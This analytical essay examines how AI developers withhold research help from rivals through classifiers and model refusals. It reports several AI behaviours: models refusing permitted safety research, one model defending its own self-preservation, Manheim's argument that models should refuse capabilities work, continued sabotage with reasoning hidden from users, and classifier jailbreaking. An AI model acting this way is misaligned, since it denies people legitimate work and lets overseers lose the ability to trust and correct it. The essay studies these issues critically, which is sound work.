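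The restriction also became much milder for a while without any change of policy. In June, fallback meant a clear loss of ability. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. On July 24, Anthropic released Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) rated the model's abilities in AI research and development as comparable to those of Mythos 5. Because the rule sends flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, Fable 5 users whose requests triggered the classifier would now get help from a model about as good at that work. Fable 5.1, which improved most on technical work in a terminal and on long tasks, presumably reopened the gap. How much help Anthropic withholds therefore depends partly on the order in which it releases its models.

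### How many flags are correct

Even a good classifier's flags are mostly wrong when the requests it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose that Fable 5 receives 1,000,000 requests and that 300 of them really are attempts to develop a frontier model. The classifier correctly flags 90% of those, or 270. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,700, or about 1,000. Only about one in five of the roughly 1,270 flags is correct.

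All these rates are assumptions, since Anthropic has not published the real ones. The false-flag rate matters most, as the table shows with targeted requests held at 300 and the catch rate at 90%.

| Share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | about 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 270 | about 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.03% | 270 | about 300 | 47% |
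| 0.01% | 270 | about 100 | 73% |

Anthropic originally put the share of all traffic affected by the hidden safeguard at 0.03%. If that is right, the safeguard can't have wrongly affected much more than 0.03% of legitimate requests, even if every flag was a mistake. That is well below the 0.1% in the example. But the estimate doesn't show how many of those 300 flags per million requests were correct, and users had no way to find out.

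The share of correct flags also falls if the restriction succeeds. Suppose most of the targeted developers give up and move to another company's model, so that only 30 of the million requests are real attempts. The classifier now makes 27 correct flags and still about 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 38 is correct, and almost all of the remaining burden falls on people Anthropic never meant to stop.

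If an agent sends 200 requests during a project, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the project has an 18% chance of at least one. In practice, false flags would cluster among teams whose ordinary work looks like pretraining, as some safety research does. Such a team might trigger the classifier every day, while most customers never trigger it.

A developer could improve these odds by judging accounts as well as single requests. Over a month, a student who asks about one crashed job looks different from a lab that asks about thousands of chips. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, which would allow that kind of check, though a careful rival could spread its work over many accounts.

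### Hidden against visible withholding

The main argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible one gives attackers feedback. AISI has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which gets past Anthropic's classifiers by repeatedly changing a prompt based on whether the last version was flagged. A notice that a safeguard has been triggered gives the attacker the signal this method needs. Even without such a method, someone who sees the notice can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of seven attempts will more likely than not succeed. A hidden safeguard gives the person no cue to retry.

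This is also why Anthropic expected the visible version to produce more false positives. If attackers can find the edge of the restricted area, the developer has to restrict a wider area, which includes more legitimate work. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning and thinks the hidden version was better for users, judged purely by the answers they would receive.

It is uncertain how long secrecy would have worked. Anthropic had announced the policy, so its targets knew what to look for. One commenter on the *Thoughts* essay expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours and then treat weakened answers like refusals. Another replied that a lab that had never seen the full model do AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with. This is a fair point about a new model, but an organisation with good engineers can test the model on tasks they have already solved and see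 whether it does suspiciously badly.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also questions why Anthropic used visible fallback against hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons, since hidden weakening should be most valuable against them if it is harder to evade. Secrecy is easier to justify in those cases because a single successful evasion could be disastrous. A rival AI developer, by contrast, wants the model to do a lot of work and has to get past the classifier every time. A jailbreak that kept working would weaken this distinction, but until someone finds one, Anthropic can tolerate some evasion by rivals.

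These benefits have to be weighed against the effect on everyone else. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden safeguard that triggers on 0.03% of requests does more damage than you would expect from that rate if it makes people suspicious of 3% of requests, or if half of all organisations start to wonder about odd answers. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often. His numbers are illustrations, but the protests support his main point, since many of the people who complained would probably never have triggered the safeguard.

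Secrecy also stops users from reporting mistakes, so the developer has less reason to fix them. According to the essay, complaints about earlier Claude safeguards helped Anthropic make them more precise. A developer could also widen a secret restriction over time, and outsiders would notice at most that the model seemed to be getting worse. The commenter with the doubtful mathematics wrote that Opus 4.8's work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch. That suggests the false flag did little harm, but also that nobody would have reported it without the notice.

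Mowshowitz does offer one defence of hidden limits, that every AI company already has them. For example, training makes models avoid sexual or violent material, and users see no notice when it does. But these limits are part of the model that everyone gets, so outside testers can measure them. Hidden degradation applies only to some requests, so a researcher would not have learned from a published test of Fable 5 how good its help was on their own project.

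Hidden degradation also makes misalignment harder to recognise. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic describes a possible danger that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. To a user, such a model would look much the same as one that its developer had deliberately weakened. Lambert even called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Anthropic's decision was a company policy, not a sign of bad goals in the model, but when a developer secretly weakens its model, poor performance becomes less useful as a warning of misalignment.

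Visible fallback has a safety drawback of its own, though it appears to be small. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on, behaviour got slightly worse on several measures because the model that took over was sometimes less well aligned. That model was also less capable of giving dangerous help.

The hidden version may also have affected the model. Anthropic studies whether its models might have something like welfare, and Section 7.6 of the Fable 5 system card describes two concerns about the original safeguards. Early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The company then monitored for such distress in the model's output and with probes of its internal activity, and found no increase in the version it released. This evidence leaves open whether the model feels anything.

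The other concern was that the safeguards might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible version to the hidden one but still has some objections, and Anthropic does not expect to resolve them all.

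## Whether the model itself should decline

Most requests for help with AI research never trigger a classifier, and a developer has little reason to run one on its own staff's requests. In those cases, help is withheld only if the model itself declines. Whether the model should decline depends partly on how dangerous faster AI research is and how much independence AI systems should have.

### Manheim's argument for refusing

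David Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, writes largely for the AI systems of the near future. He thinks people should stop making AI more capable, or at least slow down, but will probably fail because they are bad at coordinating when any one group can press ahead. AI systems might do better. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies that move fastest are also those that do least to make sure future systems turn out well. Until there is far more agreement about how to proceed, anyone who helps them speed up, human or AI, adds to the danger.
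2. The model that helps gets nothing out of it. It is not improving itself. It is building its replacement, and the company will discard it when the replacement is ready.
3. It can't count on the replacement to share its goals. Companies will try to bend each generation's goals towards their own and will probably fail, and the result is unlikely to match what the current model values.
4. Even a model that would be happy to see humans lose control should hesitate, because no particular AI system has to gain the control that humans lose. Manheim expects unchecked acceleration to lead to a "Malthusian equilibrium", in which competition eats up whatever anyone has beyond bare survival. He thinks that would be almost as bad for AI systems as for people.
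5. A model with any say in what research it does should therefore "refuse to do anything not exclusively safety dominant".

The first step is the familiar worry about speed. To persuade a system that doesn't care about people, the next three appeal to its wish to survive or pass on its values. This is awkward because safety researchers are trying to keep such wishes out of AI systems. If a model refused to work on its successor because it did not want to be replaced, its developer would have found a serious safety problem, even if the delay were welcome. The conclusion is easier to defend from the first step alone.

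Manheim doubts that the argument will have much effect. He thinks current systems have too little autonomy for it to matter, but he expects that to change, because a model that can direct its own research will need strategic awareness that would also let it follow the argument. He also argues that a company whose model refuses can punish refusal or keep trying until it gets one that complies, and that models may fail to coordinate for the same reasons people do, since each faces local incentives to go along.

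Whether a model sees any point in refusing may depend on its decision theory. Suppose one copy of a model is asked to fix one training job. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, it might reason that refusing is pointless because its refusal stops only that job. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is evidence of. Thousands of other copies run on the same weights, so if this one refuses, the others probably will too, and refusing starts to look worthwhile.

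Anthropic gave its models a published set of puzzles on which the two theories disagree. Models that understood the theories better, or had more computing power to think with, agreed more often with the evidential one. Anthropic noted that such models might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use them to monitor one another. Answers to puzzles are weak evidence of what a model would do at work, and a tacit agreement among copies of Claude would not bind another company's models. Still, copies of one model may be able to coordinate more easily than rival laboratories can.

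### The reply from human control

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that turned down a training job because it thought humanity needed more time would be autonomously pursuing the goal of benefiting humanity.

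The main reason to agree with OpenAI is that the model may be wrong. It may overestimate the danger, or fail to see that its refusal lets a more careless developer take the lead. Developers usually correct a model's mistaken views by retraining it, but that takes data, training code and experiments, which is the kind of AI research the model has stopped doing. Manheim's rule exempts work that is purely about safety, but the model would decide whether its own retraining qualified.

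Scale makes this worse. If 5% of a company's thousand engineers refused to work on a project, the other 950 could carry on. But copies of a model would tend to refuse together, and at Anthropic they already write most of the code, so their refusal would be more like a general strike than an act of individual conscience. Even a model that refused only the projects it disapproved of would in effect be setting the company's research agenda.

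This reply is more convincing against refusing in order to slow the field than against refusing a particular task that is plainly harmful. Developers do not want complete obedience. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude may refuse harmful requests even when they come from Anthropic. A model that did anything its developer asked would also obey a developer with bad intentions.

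The value of human control also depends on the people who exercise it. Manheim argues that effective human oversight of AI development does not exist. If so, a model that defers to its developer is deferring to a company that is racing its competitors. But the model's own judgement may not be better. By Manheim's own account, companies are likely to fail when they try to give their models the goals they intend, and that same unreliable process shapes the model's decisions about when to refuse.

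Manheim's doubt about retraining creates a further difficulty for his proposal. If a developer can't easily train the refusals away, they might actually slow AI research, but a mistaken refusal would be just as hard to remove. Refusals that are easy to train away threaten nobody, but they can do little more than cause a short delay and put an objection on record. That could still be useful if people inside or outside the company were prepared to listen.

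### Open refusal and covert underperformance

Manheim argues only for refusal, but refusing openly makes retraining more likely. A model convinced by Manheim's conclusion would therefore have a motive to accept the task and quietly do it badly, which might escape notice.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes openly declining from secretly giving worse help. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage on declining. Claude may turn down all or part of a task, and it "does not need to share its reasons for declining" if it thinks that wiser. But it should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping", like a conscientious objector. Anthropic does not want Claude "deceptively sandbagging", which means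 giving worse help on purpose "while implying that this is the best it can do". Mowshowitz thinks this is a good rule for people too. Anthropic's original safeguard on Fable 5 would have treated users much as the company asks Claude not to treat them.

OpenAI gives its models less room to decline on their own judgment. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent them from "causing serious harm to users or others", and to protect the company's licence to operate. Where these conflict, the model should follow "a clearly defined chain of command". OpenAI has explained that this opening statement of goals is "not meant to be a direct instruction to the model". A model therefore needs a more specific rule or instruction to decline research that it thinks endangers everyone. The goal of preventing serious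 harm and the model's own reading of OpenAI's mission are not enough. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the document.

In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The 37-page document is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). A model that obeyed the rule against hiding its reasoning could not secretly underperform for long, because people could read its reasons.

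When a model refuses openly, people can respond to its objections. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an AISI project on whether models can tell that they are being tested. The model objected that the work would trick models about their situation and make tests less trustworthy. It agreed to help after a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the project mattered. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 still refused after reading the same explanation, but the researchers at least knew that the work had not been done and could do it another way.

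If the model had covertly underperformed, they would have had to notice that something was wrong and then work out why. This is hard even for people looking for underperformance. In the same group's tests, an automated grader occasionally flagged a model for sabotaging its work. The researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm, most often because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Their best guess was that models had very occasionally misunderstood the task, but they could not completely rule out sabotage.

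A model that secretly underperformed, even for a good cause, would create the same suspicion that Anthropic's hidden safeguard did. Developers would doubt all its other work, including its safety research, whereas an open refusal would deprive them of only one piece of work.

Anthropic tests whether Claude declines openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and does not undermine legitimate oversight. For each model, another Claude steered about 1,000 conversations towards situations where following the constitution differs from ordinary good behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the results from −3 to +3. Mythos 5 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on this measure and the 14 others. The conversations were artificial, and a grader from the same family may share the model's blind spots.

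Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes stopped a task early. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words linked this to fatigue or to worry about running out of its text budget, but the model mentioned neither. The tool can produce false readings, and stopping early is very different from refusing on principle. But if the readings are right, a model's account of why it stopped can leave out the real reason.

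### What models do when asked to help with safety research

Souly and colleagues at AISI designed their study to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, not to study refusal. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the early version of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The tests took place in an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a second model played the user and simulated the output of the tested model's commands.

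They built each scenario from four choices:

- **The aim of the research.** Some aims concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or less inclined to report people to the authorities when they have done nothing wrong. Others were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics or fixing errors in how it used its tools.
- **The activity.** The model might have to write training data, summarise the results of experiments, or choose a monitor to check on another model.
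- **Whose behaviour would change.** It could be the tested model's own or that of a different one.
- **Supervision.** The tested model worked either alone or with a user.

The researchers found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The aim of the research mattered most, with both Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refusing far more when the aim concerned safety than when it was ordinary.

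Sometimes they objected to the research itself, arguing for example that a model's self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. At other times they said that an AI system should not help train itself without proper human approval, or they thought a task too sweeping and offered recommendations while leaving the changes to people. Supporters of human control might welcome the caution in the last two reasons. The first is closer to what they fear, a model protecting traits that its developers want to change.

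These results also bear on Manheim's point about replacement. If models refused because they disliked building their own replacements, they should have refused more often when the research would change them than when it would change another model. Across all the scenarios, this made no difference to how often they refused. Models did sometimes mention their involvement in their own training, but on this evidence the thought of being replaced did not drive the refusals.

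The refusals were also not very firm. The early Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less when it could reason before answering, and in some transcripts it considered refusing and then decided that it was overthinking. Models working alone often declared a task finished without attempting it, but sometimes did the work after two or three automatic messages told them to continue. Manheim's worry that companies can keep trying until a model complies looks justified, and these cases required no retraining.

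In a later study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models had to complete the tasks in all 297 scenarios without human help. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. In its post on the study, UK AISI calls this an improvement. The scenarios had changed since the first round, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. But the drop from frequent refusals to almost none is too large for that change alone to explain, so a habit of refusing can disappear within a few model releases, whatever the cause.

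Fewer refusals would make things worse if models had switched to covert resistance instead. Kirk and colleagues again found no model that began to sabotage research unprompted, though all four sometimes completed only part of a task. They also placed models midway through work that an earlier assistant had begun to undermine, and checked whether they would continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user did not match its own reasoning, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Few models are likely to inherit work like this in practice, so these figures do not measure how often sabotage would happen, but they are a reason not to treat a low refusal rate as proof of honest cooperation.

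The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. In the first study, Sonnet 4.5 raised this possibility in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. In the second, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Opus 4.7, which had the cleanest record, was notably prone to suggest unprompted that it was being tested.

In a simpler test run by Anthropic, a model receives a single request for help with code that has a clear use in AI safety. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier Claude model. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than the older models. Since the two have the same weights, the extra refusals presumably come from Fable 5's safeguards rather than a difference in judgement.

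### Can a model tell safety research from capabilities research?

Manheim's rule requires a model to recognise work that is exclusively about safety. In the first AISI study, the models that refused most often got this nearly backwards. They were more willing to improve another model's mathematics, which is capabilities research, than to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers had picked safety topics that they already knew produced unusual behaviour, so the comparison is not quite fair. But it shows that a model can be reluctant mainly about safety research, which can look more sinister than speeding up a training run because it often involves changing a model's values, limiting its independence or studying how it might deceive people.

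The way a task was framed sometimes mattered too. The model playing the user had instructions to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a worrying one. For example, an assignment to improve a model's mathematics became one to teach it to solve homework problems instead of giving pupils guidance. Models sometimes refused that version, although the underlying capability was much the same. When the researchers removed the instructions to look for misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

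*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small 2025 experiment that tested four models on rewriting harmful requests as safe ones of the same length and technical level, using 100 examples and three runs. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave poor or incomplete answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The author concluded that cautious public models may be less useful for safety research. The models are now old, and a single task is limited evidence. The refusals may have increased because people also use the phrase as an excuse when they want something harmful, in which case the models were reacting to the phrase and not to the research.

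A model that helped with everything would also have a near-zero refusal rate, so the newer models' low rates do not show that they have learned the distinction. Researchers could test for this by giving a model pairs of tasks with nearly identical code, one meant to make a system more capable and the other to make it safer, and seeing whether it declined only the first. Even a model that passed would depend on what it was told about a task's purpose. A lab could describe a capabilities training run as a safety experiment, and the model would often be unable to check from within a single task.

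## How much withholding would slow a developer down

A developer that loses access to one AI model can use the next best one available, so it loses only the difference between the two, which can be much smaller than the total benefit it gets from AI. When Anthropic diverts a request away from Fable 5, the user still gets an answer from an Opus model, and can also try one of OpenAI's models or run an open-weight model on their own chips.

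### A formula for the delay

Amdahl's law makes it possible to estimate the delay. Let *f* be the share of a project that AI speeds up, measured by how long the work would take without AI. Let *s* be how many times faster that share goes with AI. The overall speed-up, *S*, is then:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The term (1 − *f*) is the time spent on work that AI doesn't help with, which stays the same. The term *f*/*s* is the time the rest of the work takes with AI's help.

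A hypothetical project would take 12 months without AI, and AI can speed up 60% of the work. If the best model makes that part three times as fast, the project takes 12 × (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 7.2 months. If the developer must use a fallback model that makes it only 2.5 times as fast, the project takes 12 × (0.4 + 0.6/2.5) = 7.68 months, about two weeks longer. Withholding the best model therefore removes a tenth of the 4.8 months that AI would have saved.

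The table shows how the delay changes with other assumptions about the same 12-month project.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up with best model | Speed-up with substitute | Months with best model | Months with substitute | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 (no AI) | 7.2 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
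| 95% | 30 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A much weaker substitute turns two weeks into more than three and a half months. The share of the work that AI speeds up matters too. At 60%, even an infinitely fast model could not finish the project in less than 4.8 months, because people still do the rest at their own pace. Large differences between models therefore have less effect on the total time. As the share approaches 100%, human work no longer reduces that effect. The last two rows have the same delay in months, but the project takes 17% longer in the first of them and nearly 80% longer in the second. If AI research becomes almost fully automatic, a developer limited to a model a third as fast will work at not much more than a third of the speed.

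That point has probably not arrived. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a project needs a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice people do more of the tasks that have become faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time, and every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their code output could at most have doubled, however fast Claude wrote it. So either much of the new code is of little value, or extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

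Kwa therefore uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which speeding up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* multiplies output by *s* to the power *f*. With the values from the example, the project takes 6.2 months with the best model and 6.9 with the fallback. The delay is about three weeks, compared with two under the earlier formula, so the choice of formula matters less than the quality of the fallback.

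A more serious omission is computing power. Researchers who write experiments three times as fast still have to wait for chips to run them. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. On that estimate, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done speed up progress only 1.77 times, and they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the pace. A developer that is short of chips would lose less from withholding than Amdahl's law suggests, because its staff would have had to spend some of the saved time waiting for results. Kwa also says that computing power is tripling every year, and withholding would not slow that growth.

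The formula also leaves out the effect of one project on the next. A lab uses each new model to help build its successor, so if a model is finished two weeks late, that help also starts two weeks late. Even if the lab never falls more than two weeks behind, the same delay produces a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The best-known measurement, a METR trial from the first half of 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. It found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Some who did take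 part held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. METR (2026) quotes one who avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Both problems lead the trial to understate how much AI helps.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of what they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of the difference probably comes from work that people would never have bothered to do by hand, such as an interactive dashboard for data that nobody urgently needs. Value is the better measure for withholding, since losing this kind of work would not slow a lab down much. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's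 effect on their own speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Anthropic's evidence about itself has also been uneven. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the evidence did not support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, because later evidence showed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research on its own in key fields.

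By August, Anthropic was reporting a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2", in its new Risk Report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the time before AI helped, as the point where automated research may start to become dangerous, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below this threshold, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

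METR saw a private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

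The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

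Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. That would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.7 times.

Kwa starts from lines of code instead of benchmark scores, and estimates that coding agents multiply the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up overall progress about 1.7 times, close to the 1.67 implied by the 12-month example above with the best model. This agreement is not strong evidence for either figure, because many other combinations of *f* and *s* give the same total, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026),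 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. For the September system card of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and added a few tests of its own. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are also a form of withholding, though of ideas rather than labour, and they leave people trying to judge whether withholding is worthwhile without some of the best evidence.

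All these figures compare AI with no AI, or with the AI of an earlier period. The effect of withholding depends on the difference between two models available at the same time, and only one of METR's studies comes close to measuring that difference. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

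Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June, so this is an estimate of how much a model four months newer helps. If the same ratio held for all the AI-assisted work in the 12-month example, the substitute would speed that work up by a factor of 1.67 instead of three. The project would take 9.1 months, a delay of almost two months instead of two weeks. This is probably near the high end, because making code run faster has a clear score, which suits AI models well, and because Anthropic's actual fallback in June, Opus 4.8, was newer than the model in the experiment.

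### How far behind the substitutes are

Many developers would lose little on most tasks if only one company restricted its model, because they could buy another that is nearly as good. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch AI's index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The index is only a rough guide to real work, though. When Epoch tried both models on tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it expects of its employees.

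The classifier does almost nothing to slow down Anthropic's strongest rivals, OpenAI and Google, because they can use their own models, including unreleased ones, instead of Claude. It mainly affects developers that are good enough to attempt a frontier model but do not have their own model as good as Claude.

Some of those developers may be unable to buy from any American company. They can still use open-weight models, which no supplier can cut off once they have downloaded them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each leading open model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship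 open models were also two to six months behind when they came out.

A developer that lost Fable 5's help in June therefore had to wait less than six months, until December 1, to download a model with an equal score. One that lost Fable 5.1's help in September had to wait only 64 days for Kimi.

Other measurements mostly agree, though the lag varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on how long a task models can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. By its estimate, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, but either would do for work that would take a person less than eight hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

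Public test scores may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train models to do well on public questions, and real research is more like answering private ones. The lag in AI research could therefore be well over four months, but none of these studies measures it directly.

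The lag also limits how far withholding can set a developer back. Suppose the best substitute always trails the best model by four months. The restricted developer then gets each improvement in its tools four months late, so it can never fall more than four months behind where it would otherwise have been, however long the restriction lasts. In practice it would lose less, because it would do some of its work without AI and would get more chips in the meantime.

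This limit could fail if withholding also slows down the companies that make the substitutes, because the substitutes would then fall further behind. This is possible, since makers of open-weight models are themselves likely targets of withholding. But one company's restriction probably won't have that effect as long as these makers can use each other's models and OpenAI's.

### Why restraint by one supplier fails

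Even a company that is willing to lose customers by withholding help faces a version of the race objection, because those customers can go elsewhere.

Bostrom, with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named the general form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several parties can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose five companies could sell equally good help with AI research, and that selling it would do more harm than good. Each company considers the question honestly and has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that selling is fine. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. With ten companies it is about 11%. The help can reach the market even if no company is reckless, because the most optimistic company determines the outcome.

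Bostrom and colleagues suggested that anyone in this position should give weight to others' decisions not to act, and be more willing to defer to the group. AI companies may already do this to some extent. They hire from the same pool of people and read the same research, so their mistakes are less independent than the calculation assumes, which weakens the curse. But they also earn money from customers that other companies turn away. A company that sells the help may have misjudged the danger, or it may have judged it correctly and want the revenue.

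The curse is a problem only when there are several suppliers. If one company had the only useful model, the opposite mistake would matter, because a single unnecessary refusal would deprive everybody of the help.

### When withholding would matter

Withholding could slow a developer down substantially if the withheld model were far better than anything else the developer could use. No publicly available model has such a lead now, but a company may have an unreleased model that does. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased model, Model 2, that its staff used heavily. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He thought Anthropic might have held it back partly for fear of speeding up other developers, though Anthropic told Axios that it routinely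 trains exploratory models it never means to release. On Anthropic's general index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress.

How much withholding slows a developer depends as much on how many suppliers withhold as on how far ahead their models are. Today, a developer refused by one company can switch to another. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withheld the same help, a developer without a strong model of its own would have to use open-weight models, which are roughly three to six months behind. In METR's one measurement, a gap of that size corresponded to a 1.8-times speed-up on a suitable task, which is enough to matter in a close race.

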